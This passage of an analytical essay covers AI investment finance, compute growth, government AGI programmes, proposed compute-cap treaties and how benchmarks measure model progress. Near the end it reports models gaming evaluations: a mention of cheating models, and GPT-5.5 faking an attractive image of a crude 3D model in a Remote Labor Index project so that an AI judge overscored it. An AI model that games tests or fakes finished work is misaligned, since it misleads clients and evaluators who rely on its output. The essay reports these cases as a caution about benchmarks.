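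Supporters of the investment have a good reply to the lower rows: AGI does not have to cover the whole cost, because the same chips serve today's customers. If ordinary uses of AI brought in 80 per cent of the roughly $470 billion a year that Goldman's target requires, the hope of AGI would have to justify only the remaining $95 billion or so. Barnett also expects large returns from AI that can do only remote work. Betting on AGI is much easier to defend when the rest of the business nearly pays for itself than when AGI is the only reason for building.

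Stock market investors seem to value Anthropic in roughly this way. They paid a price that values the company at about $1.5 trillion (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026)). A 10 per cent return on that sum is $150 billion of profit a year. To earn that at its adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, Anthropic would need $1 trillion of annual revenue, about fifteen times the present rate. At a margin of 30 per cent, it would need $500 billion. Buyers at this price must expect years of very fast growth, though not necessarily AGI.

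### Debt and the limits of financing

A small chance of an enormous gain can persuade a shareholder, who would get a share of it, but it should not persuade a lender. If a company that borrowed to build data centres ends up owning the most valuable technology in history, its lenders still get only their interest and their money back. A lender who charges 6 per cent on a one-year loan loses money on average if the chance that the borrower repays nothing is above 5.7 per cent. So the more of the investment companies fund with debt, the more they need likely revenue to justify it.

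Companies are borrowing more. The credit rating agency S&P expects Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX all to spend more cash than they generate in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery before 2029 (Gibson, 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). They are making up the difference with debt, new shares and long leases. Some use special purpose vehicles, separate companies that borrow and own the data centres, and some guarantee the future value of the equipment to whoever finances it. These arrangements make it harder to see how much a company owes. 赵 mentions about $3 trillion of commitments that are missing from both the companies' balance sheets and Goldman's calculation.

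S&P's models generally assume that from 2028 revenue will grow faster and investment will grow more slowly. The forecast of recovery therefore depends partly on the companies deciding to restrain their spending, which each may be reluctant to do first.

In November the investment bank Jefferies reported that corporate bond spreads, the extra interest that companies pay compared with governments, had widened noticeably, and that the cost of insuring against default had risen (金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026)). Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the race to invest may peak in 2026, or at least pause. Wider spreads are a warning, but they don't show that the investment will fail, because lenders charge more whenever a borrower takes on a lot of new debt, even for a good project. For the strongest companies, a slightly higher interest rate also matters much less than customer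 demand.

Sceptics also point to circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a laboratory and the laboratory spends the money on the supplier's chips or data centres. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a laboratory, and the laboratory pays it $10 billion in rent. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue, but no customer outside the two companies has paid for anything. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of one class of non-voting shares as primarily "strategic business partners", which shows that some of the company's shareholders also do business with it.

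This is not by itself a sign of weak demand, because a supplier that believes in its customer may sensibly take part of its payment in shares. The way to judge such deals is to count only money from outside the circle. By that measure, Anthropic's sales nearly cover its operating costs, while OpenAI's cover about half of its own or less, so OpenAI's suppliers depend much more on investors' money.

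Those investors have become more selective. Anthropic's public offering raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)), or about $119.5 billion including a private placement, but its valuation was below the $2 trillion people had earlier expected. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80 per cent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027 (The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026)). According to Radar Digital, OpenAI has cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, which would last about six months at its expected 2027 rate.

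### What a fall in funding would do to compute

In his essay for Epoch AI, Barnett cites his colleagues' analysis that training compute could keep growing at its historical rate until at least 2030 if investors are willing to pay for it. The forecasts that Vanguard collected suggest they will not pay for quite that much, with spending reaching about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then staying between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Compute would still grow because each dollar buys more operations every year, but it would grow more slowly than before.

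The compute in use grew about 2.4-fold in 2026, according to a rough calculation. This assumes that a constant share of Vanguard's totals is spent on chips, that a dollar buys 1.4 times as many operations each year as the year before, and that chips last five years.

| Yearly spending after 2026 | Growth in compute, 2027 | Growth in compute, 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard's consensus forecasts | 2.2× | 1.8× |
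| Stays at $777 billion | 1.8× | 1.6× |
| Falls by half, to about $390 billion | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Stops completely | 0.97× | 0.96× |

Even if spending fell by half, the amount of compute would still grow every year, but its logarithmic growth rate would be a little under two-fifths of its 2026 level. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute, the horizon's growth would eventually slow by about as much, unless AI researchers made up for the slower growth in compute. If spending stopped, nearly all existing chips would keep working for a few years, since companies bought most of them recently. The first two years of a funding crisis would therefore be worse for data centre owners than for the people who use the data centres.

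The calculation is probably too optimistic about current chip prices, since components are getting more expensive. In a slump they would get cheaper, which would make the downturn less severe.

A fall in funding would affect some laboratories more than others. If OpenAI could no longer pay for its data centres, their owners would look for other tenants, and a laboratory with cash, such as Anthropic, or a company with its own profits, such as Google, could rent them for less. The largest training runs might then keep growing while the industry as a whole cut back, but fewer companies would be able to attempt them.

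When a laboratory is short of money, research is likely to suffer first because experiments, unlike inference, bring in no immediate revenue. Suppose a laboratory uses half of its compute to serve customers and half for research (training and experiments). If its total compute grows 1.4-fold in a year while the compute it needs for customers doubles, serving customers will take as much compute as the whole laboratory had a year before, and the compute left for research will shrink by a fifth.

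## Whether governments should fund or restrain the pursuit of general AI

If investors stopped paying for larger training runs, governments could pay instead, for different reasons. Investors count only the profit they keep, while a government also counts lower prices for customers, lost wages and the danger of another country developing general AI first. In the earlier example, AI took over work for which employers now pay $9 trillion a year. The country becomes richer only by what those workers produce once they do something else, minus the cost of running the AI. The $9 trillion is not itself a public gain, because it already goes to workers.

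A government also has to ask what its money would add. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or roughly $30 billion in today's money. The nine cloud companies in TrendForce's forecast invest that much in less than two weeks. Public money is therefore easiest to justify for things that companies neglect because they can't profit from them.

### The proposal for an AGI Manhattan Project

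Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. All twelve commissioners backed a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI as the first of 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*. They proposed two specific measures but, as Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out, did not say how much to spend.

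The first was to let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Lenders would welcome such a reliable customer, but taxpayers would take on much of the risk that demand falls short. The second was a "DX rating", the highest priority under American defence supply rules, which obliges suppliers to fill rated orders before all others. When chips are scarce, the rating diverts them from commercial customers to the programme without increasing supply.

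The main argument for the programme is strategic. Commissioner Jacob Helberg pointed to China's rapid progress towards AGI and warned of a shift in global power. A freelance journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for a race "threadbare". Even if there is a race, the winner's lead may be short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A lead of that length matters greatly only if AI can speed up its own development.

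American spending may also help Chinese developers. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones. If that is right, a programme that improved American models would also improve Chinese ones, unless it stopped the extraction.

Congress does not appear to have set up the programme. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project, but the mission aims to speed up science using the Department of Energy's computers and data. Trump has also announced a group of senior officials, which can coordinate policy but is not a research programme. This "Super Intelligence Force", announced in October 2026, is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence,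 and includes the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The commission's attention has partly moved to data. Its vice-chair, Mike Kuiken, said in August 2026 that a national data strategy was its most important recommendation, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 观察者网. He was presenting a report about data, so his remark is weak evidence that the commission has given up on AGI. But USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) also has a chapter on how China turns data into an asset, and another on China's bid to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to model parameters. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) says the commission's 30 recommendations focus on AI, chips and data security.

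### Public computers for research

The case for public computing capacity is stronger than the case for joining the race to build general AI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) notes that even top universities have only a fraction of the compute that large companies use. This gap lets companies decide what the field works on.

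Some useful research would cost a government little. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100 chips at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 of them would cost about $31 million. At a third of their top speed, they could do nearly 3,000 training runs a day of 10^19 operations each. That is the size of the final runs in the papers that introduced the Transformer and mixture-of-experts. If Sutskever is right that the field is short of ideas, a public laboratory could test many ideas on these chips.

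It would need a far larger budget, or a partner with a much larger computer, to find out which of them still work in a frontier run. Even a $30 billion programme would spend less than the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 alone. That $30 billion would buy nearly a million H100s for universities, not counting the cost of buildings and electricity.

### Paying for wider use

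China's "AI Plus" policy aims mainly to get people and businesses to use AI. The State Council's August 2025 guideline targets more than 70 per cent penetration for AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and sets goals for officials and companies instead of creating a single fund.

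The American commission takes this approach seriously. Its August study, as reported by 观察者网, argued that American companies have largely used up the open internet as training material, while China is collecting data from factories and businesses that web crawlers cannot reach. Chinese companies have begun listing their datasets on exchanges in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. The commission thinks data from industrial robots may give China an advantage in robot software. Such an advantage would come from using AI widely rather than from racing to build the best chatbot.

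It is hard to say how much AI Plus has achieved, because Chinese developers might have made similar choices without it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes their interest in other kinds of progress both to constraints on the industry and to the government's priorities. The House report finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy. It calls their free distribution a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital, and says American companies choose them for their price, adaptability and near-frontier performance. The chairmen's first group of recommendations is to build an American alternative, and this case for government action on cheap models does not depend on AGI.

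India's government has openly preferred smaller models. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said at Davos in January 2026 that models with 20 to 50 billion parameters could do about 95 per cent of the work. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, pays for shared chips, datasets, training, start-ups and Indian models. One company it supports, Sarvam AI, released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026. The releases show that a modest budget can produce a working model, but they don't test the minister's 95 per cent estimate, which depends on what users need.

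Smaller models also use less energy per task. A model with 50 billion parameters uses about 100 billion operations per token, less than a fifth of what GPT-4 reportedly uses, and on the same chips electricity use falls roughly in proportion. But government subsidies make AI cheaper to use, and the resulting increase in use, known as the rebound effect, could cancel the saving.

A small-model policy also depends on somebody else's large models. Developers often distil small models from bigger ones, so a country like India can get much of the benefit of frontier spending without paying for it. This is sensible for India, but it would stop working if every country did the same, or if the leading companies kept their best models to themselves.

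Public investment in efficiency should not depend on a forecast that scaling is about to end. In 2022 CSET, the Georgetown centre where Andrew Lohn works, warned that growth in training compute would soon slow, and perhaps already had, because of cost, scarce chips and the difficulty of coordinating many processors. It concluded that progress would require a partial shift towards efficiency. Methods improved, but developers also kept scaling, and GPT-6 Astra probably used about 30 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

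### Whether AGI is a useful goal

Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues object to AGI as a goal for the whole field, whoever pays. Their paper describes six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use one word for different goals and think they agree.
- Vague concepts make scientific claims hard to test.
- Researchers treat political and ethical choices as purely technical.
- Incentives or luck decide which goals the field adopts.
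- Developers rely on a tool's generality to put off deciding what it is for.
- The people and disciplines that AI affects have little say in its goals.

The commission's proposal illustrates the first two. It defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they would surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that matched a typical person at everything might meet the first part of this definition but would fail the second. An official judging whether the programme had succeeded would not know which part to apply.

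The paper cites OpenAI as an example of the influence of incentives. OpenAI publicly defines AGI in terms of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly used a different test, the ability to generate at least $100 billion in profit. A company may reasonably aim for that, but a government would need some reason to think the profit measured a public benefit.

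Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend more specific and more varied goals, and a larger role for other disciplines and for the people affected. They also discuss the reply that researchers could keep AGI as a goal and define it better. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, for instance, proposed levels of AGI similar to those for self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such efforts might avoid the traps, but object that people usually want AGI as a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now encourages hype however carefully researchers define it.

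A better reply is that general models have turned out to be a good way of reaching many specific goals, because one expensive pre-training run can support programming, translation and mathematics. Many cheap, specialised models exist only because a developer first trained a large general one. On this view, generality is worth pursuing even for someone who cares only about particular uses.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could accept most of this, since it justifies building general models without making AGI the goal. The remaining dispute is over how to divide the money. Their advice to be specific suits a public programme well, because an agency could pay for a system that completes month-long tasks of a stated kind at 80 per cent reliability and then check whether it had got one. Their suggestion of spreading compute more evenly among many approaches has a drawback, because some methods show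 most of their value only in large runs. If an agency divided its chips among a hundred projects, each might have too few to find such a method.

### How efficiency erodes a cap on training

Some researchers want governments to stop the pursuit of AGI. They fear that it would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every cognitive task, before anyone knows how to control it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, which draws on the treaties against nuclear and chemical weapons.

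Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a more detailed plan, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 operations.

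A fixed cap gets weaker as methods improve. If efficiency rises by a factor of g each year, a run at the cap after t years does the work of

10^24 × g^t

operations with today's methods. To hold capability steady, governments would have to divide the cap by g every year. The table shows what this means for several of the rates discussed earlier, taking Astra's training run as 6 × 10^26 operations.

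| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until a run at the cap matches Astra's | Years until an unmonitored run does the work of today's cap | Cap needed after 5 years to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35× | 21 | 15 | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| 1.9× | 10 | 7.2 | 4 × 10^22 |
| 3× | 5.8 | 4.2 | 4.1 × 10^21 |
| 10× | 2.8 | 2 | 10^19 |

At the threefold rate Scher and colleagues use, a training run small enough to need no permission could, after a little over four years, achieve as much as the largest run the treaty now allows. The limit on chips would weaken as well. Sixteen H100s running for a year at a third of their top speed perform about 1.7 × 10^23 operations. In less than two years, that many operations would be worth 10^24 of today's. Scher and colleagues warn that governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, and they consider such monitoring morally undesirable and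 perhaps impossible.

Regulators with more modest aims face the opposite pressure. Epoch AI notes that a fixed compute threshold, such as the one in the European Union's AI Act, covers more models as training runs grow, so regulators must either deal with many models or raise the threshold. Raising it keeps the workload manageable but exempts models that are more capable because of both greater compute and better methods. CNAS, a Washington think tank, expects a similar pattern in the market, with high costs leaving only a few companies at the frontier while older capabilities spread quickly.

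This erosion is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, although they call that "normally a bad idea". They worry about sudden advances as well as the steady trend, citing an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. The next such jump might come without warning, and different kinds of AI might need far less compute than today's. Verification would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

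### What scale-dependent gains mean for policy

Evidence that the largest past gains depended on scale leads Forethought to conclude that a cap would last longer than the threefold rate suggests, because part of that rate came from increases in the size of training runs that a cap would forbid. There would then be less need to restrict research. The first two rows of the table use the slower rates that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed for fixed compute. At those rates, the cap lasts about ten or twenty years instead of six.

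Those rates come from runs a million times smaller than the cap, so they may be too low for runs of 10^24 operations. They also cover only pre-training. A developer under the cap could still use reinforcement learning, give the model more time to reason, or distil from existing stronger models.

Stronger scale-dependence makes a cap more effective, but it also increases what a country gains by breaking it. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, roughly as C^0.4. If researchers working under the cap published a method whose advantage grew at a similar rate, a secret run of 10^26 operations would have a hundred times the compute of a legal run and get about 6.3 times the benefit from the method.

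Forethought also concludes that governments would struggle to hold back better methods while letting compute grow, because methods that depend on scale become easier to notice as training runs get larger. It suggests that if nobody had discovered the Transformer, a good version would now beat an LSTM by a thousandfold and even a very bad one by perhaps a hundredfold, so a researcher would need little skill to see that the bad version worked.

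### The treaty and AI 2040

This second conclusion is a problem for *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that recommends "Plan A". The non-profit, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, released the scenario in July 2026, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Like the treaty, the deal depends on finding the world's AI chips and moving them to places where both sides can inspect them.

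The treaty caps each run at 10^24 operations. AI 2040 instead tries to slow the improvement of methods and lets the largest runs grow from 10^26 operations to 10^32 by 2035, which is about 4.6-fold growth a year, slightly faster than the historical fourfold. If effective compute had been growing twelvefold a year, capability would still rise at 62 per cent of its former pace (ln 4.6 / ln 12) even if methods stopped improving.

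They probably would not stop. If a method's advantage grew with scale as the Transformer's did, it would increase about 250-fold between 10^26 and 10^32 operations. A trick that halved the compute needed for training at 10^26 operations would cut it about 500-fold at 10^32, and it is hard to imagine every inspector and company agreeing to ignore that. This estimate assumes that the next important method scales like the Transformer, which is only one example.

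Plan A has some protection against this because it limits capability. Both countries would raise a shared ceiling together, then pause in the mid-2030s with AI at about the level of the best human experts. If methods improved faster than expected, regulators could approve less compute. But a ceiling on capability requires measuring it reliably, and METR's trouble with cheating models shows how difficult that is. Scher and colleagues prefer a low compute cap partly because nobody can predict when a model will become dangerous.

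The plans also differ on how long a deal can last. Scher and colleagues want one that could hold for decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2040, gives three reasons for moving faster. He says arms control agreements tend to collapse, citing the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Chips and methods also keep improving, so a dangerous system would eventually fit on hardware that is easy to hide. Finally, a country might conceal some chips from the start.

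The planners think that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a secret project with the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. The time estimate also depends on how quickly methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year and the secret project learned of each advance, it would take just under four years for 1.5 per cent of a country's chips to match what all of them can do today. If efficiency grew 1.35-fold a year, it would take about 14 years.

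Plan A would nevertheless publish AI research. This would give companies less reason to look for better methods, since rivals could copy them at once, but it would also inform anyone running a secret project. In the online discussion of the plan, one critic wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances and have China and the United States each place officials in the other's laboratories. Another participant asked how a deal could survive once both governments knew of a very efficient method that either could run in secret. A third would restrict the supply of compute but let methods improve, and guessed that this could gain 15 to 30 years. Forethought's first conclusion supports this third option more than it supports Plan A.

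Stopping also has drawbacks. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI and America's lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and create powers that governments could abuse. They also say that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to agree to it. Their case rests on a roughly 10 per cent chance of human extinction, and someone who thinks the risk is a thousand times smaller has little reason to accept those drawbacks.

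### Which efficiency work a cap could permit

A government might hope to ban stronger models while encouraging cheaper ones. The natural distinction is between techniques that mostly widen access to existing capabilities, such as distilling or quantising a finished model, and better architectures and training methods, which also make the models produced by large training runs more powerful.

A cap of 10^24 operations on training compute would also block some cheap models by accident. Under that cap, a model with 50 billion parameters, the top of the range India's minister recommended, could train on at most 3.3 trillion tokens. Developers now often train models of this size on far more text to save compute at inference. DeepSeek V3, the best-known example of efficient training, used more than three times the limit.

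Cheaper inference also raises capability. If running a model costs a tenth as much, a company can spend the same money to let it reason ten times as long about a hard problem, or to run ten times as many copies to assist with research. To prevent these gains, a government would have to control how people use models as well as how developers train them. Scher and colleagues say this would take more invasive measures than their treaty proposes.

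## Whether newer models still do more useful work

India's preference for small models and Selland's suspicion of overshooting both assume that most work would gain little from a stronger model. The Indian minister put the share of such work at about 95 per cent. The accuracy of that estimate depends heavily on whether one measures work by requests, hours or money.

### What would count as a plateau

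A practical plateau means that stronger models no longer do noticeably better on most of the tasks people use them for. The claim that models have reached one is too vague to refute, because "noticeably" and "most" can mean almost anything. A testable version has to specify the tasks, the weight of each, the smallest gain that counts and the period covered.

Testers could check for a plateau by giving the same tasks to today's best model and the best model of two years ago. People who do such work for a living would judge the results without knowing which model produced them. Progress would count as having plateaued if the share of acceptable results had risen by less than two percentage points on tasks that carry more than half of the total weight.

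The choice of weights can decide the answer. The table describes an imaginary company whose staff send 1,000 requests a month.

| Task | Requests | Time a person would need | Value of an acceptable result | Acceptable, old model | Acceptable, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting an email | 500 | 5 minutes | $1 | 97% | 97% |
| Looking up a fact | 300 | 5 minutes | $1 | 95% | 96% |
| Analysing a spreadsheet | 150 | 1 hour | $20 | 70% | 80% |
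| Writing a small program | 50 | 10 hours | $300 | 30% | 50% |

The first two tasks gain less than two points, so they count as saturated. They make up 80 per cent of the requests, but only 9 per cent of the hours and 4 per cent of the possible value. This company is far from a plateau in hours or money, even though it has reached one in requests. With the new model, the share of requests that get an acceptable result rises only from 89 to 92 per cent, but the value of those results rises by 45 per cent.

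Counting requests is a sensible way to estimate how often a cheaper model would be good enough. An investor should care more about the value of the work, which is harder to measure. For example, a poet's fee would overstate the value of a chatbot's birthday poem, because the user would not otherwise have hired a poet.

A sample of real requests is also biased, because people mostly ask for things they expect a model to do well. A sample from any year would therefore seem to leave little room for improvement. A fair sample would include work that people still do themselves.

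The test also has to be large and cover a long enough period. Testers need about 1,500 judged results for each model to tell an acceptance rate of 95 per cent from one of 97 per cent with reasonable confidence. The period matters because progress can be uneven. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index rose by 1.5 points in the 13 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023, then by nearly 27 points in the next 19 months. Anyone judging by the first year alone would have concluded that progress had levelled off, just before the fastest progress so far.

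### When a test runs out of room

A benchmark can stop registering progress long before progress stops. To compare models across several mathematics tests, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard formula for the chance that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a one-unit gain in ability raises a 50 per cent chance of success to 73 per cent, but a 95 per cent chance only to 98 per cent. If the test also has a few faulty questions, even that small gain may disappear.

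*Introducing SWE-2* (2026), from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, shows the effect clearly. It gives scores for seven models on an older and a newer version of Terminal-Bench, which tests how well agents use a computer's command line.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-2 | 92.8% | 27.3% |
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 57.9% |
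| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 37.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 21.5% |
| SWE-1.7 | 81.5% | 7.6% |

GPT-6 Astra scored about one point higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the older version and more than twenty points higher on the newer one. Someone who saw only the older version's scores might conclude that OpenAI's models had stopped improving.

The newer version did not stay useful for long. Eleven weeks later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) already cited it as an example of a saturated benchmark.

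Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy game in which players build a deck of cards. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all at the base difficulty to winning over 90 per cent of games, which leaves little room to measure further improvement. There is more room at the hardest difficulty, where GPT-6 Astra wins 17 per cent of games and top human players win an estimated 85 per cent.

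### When scores rise faster than usefulness

Test scores can also overstate progress when models improve more at the test than at the work. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explained that some of its tests were flawed and that its problems had leaked into training data, which means a model can pass by remembering a repair it has already seen.

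Passing the automatic tests is also a lower standard than the one software projects apply. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers who reviewed AI-written changes that had passed would have rejected many of them. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the reference solutions, and METR adjusted its figures for this. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, so the gap is partly a matter of how people use the models.

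Scores also depend on the software that connects a model to a test. ARC-AGI-3 puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9 per cent, the figure OpenAI quotes, with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both figures are genuine, but comparing an old model's score with the standard software to a new model's score with the other software would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

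### The acceleration of 2024

Combining many tests into one scale reduces these problems but does not remove them. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index grew 90 per cent faster from April 2024 than in the two years before. The index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of between 7 and 8. METR's time horizon shows a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, starting in October 2024.

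Noisy data can seem to show a change of trend when there is none, so Epoch AI tested for one more formally in April 2026. Its researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the scores available up to a given date and checked how well each predicted the next six months. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. The researchers then moved the cutoff date forward and repeated the test.

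The study found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Overall, a pair of straight lines fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several curves that bend steadily upwards fitted individual measures about as well, so the data do not show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up.

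The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions unlike those that recent reinforcement learning has focused on. That difference may explain the result. The test also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably.

These findings are strong evidence against the idea that models in general had stopped improving by early 2026, but weaker evidence about ordinary work. The three measures that accelerated rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. An index could therefore rise twice as fast without models getting any better at tasks such as writing a tactful letter.

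### Tests built from paid work

Several newer benchmarks use tasks that someone would pay for. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can already do some work tasks*, professionals from each field compared the models' work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

GPT-4o won or tied 13.7 per cent of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*, and GPT-5 won or tied 38.8 per cent, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality*. Arora (2025), in *GDPVAL*, reported that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9 per cent by December 2025, a large improvement over GPT-4o in about nineteen months.

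Some of the apparent improvement may come from presentation. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that models did much better on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs than on plain text, and suggests that neat formatting may have swayed the graders. Clients value neat formatting, but usually less than accuracy.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test. It has 240 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork, in areas such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The table shows selected models, with the number of projects calculated from the published rates.

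| Model | Projects accepted, out of 240 | Rate | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | Earlier |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1.7% | Earlier |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 2.5% | Earlier |
| Opus 4.5 | 9 | 3.8% | Earlier |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | Earlier |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | Newer |
| Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | Newer |
| Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | Newer |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the score on GDPval rose by 32 points, while the number of freelance projects completed to an acceptable standard on the Remote Labor Index rose from four to six. Someone looking only at GDPval would have concluded that AI was rapidly taking over professional work, though the Remote Labor Index suggested that almost nothing had changed. Models reached an acceptable standard on GDPval tasks first because those tasks are shorter and better specified.

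The later rise on the Remote Labor Index is partly due to better test conditions. In the new setup, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, models can use more than thirty professional programs and work for up to 24 hours, and a second agent criticises the work and sends it back for revision. The budget also rose from $30 a project to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The fairest comparison is therefore between the last three rows. Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, and with 240 projects, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

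The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge, which it calibrated on four older models. The judge matched the human verdicts overall on those models, but it scored two newer ones much higher than people had. It gave Opus 4.8 18.8 per cent instead of 8.3 and GPT-5.5 17.9 instead of 6.3, though it still ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and then used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it. The judge would have had to open the 3D file to detect this. Newer models may be better at producing work that looks finished, which is a reason to be careful with any benchmark that uses a machine to judge open-ended work.

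The coding benchmark FrontierCode is closer to real software standards than SWE-bench was. Maintainers of open-source projects write its grading criteria, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. In the second version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solutions change on average 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines of code.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
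|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models were within 8 points of one another on the old version and are almost 22 points apart on the new one. The best score on the old version was about 50 per cent, so a ceiling at 100 per cent cannot explain why the scores were so close. Perhaps the remaining tasks were too hard for every model, or developers had tuned their models to tasks of this kind.

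Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to last, which is consistent with tuning. It also came first on the old Terminal-Bench but only fourth on the new one. But the larger tasks may have exposed a weaker model. Cognition deserves some credit for publishing a test on which its product does badly.

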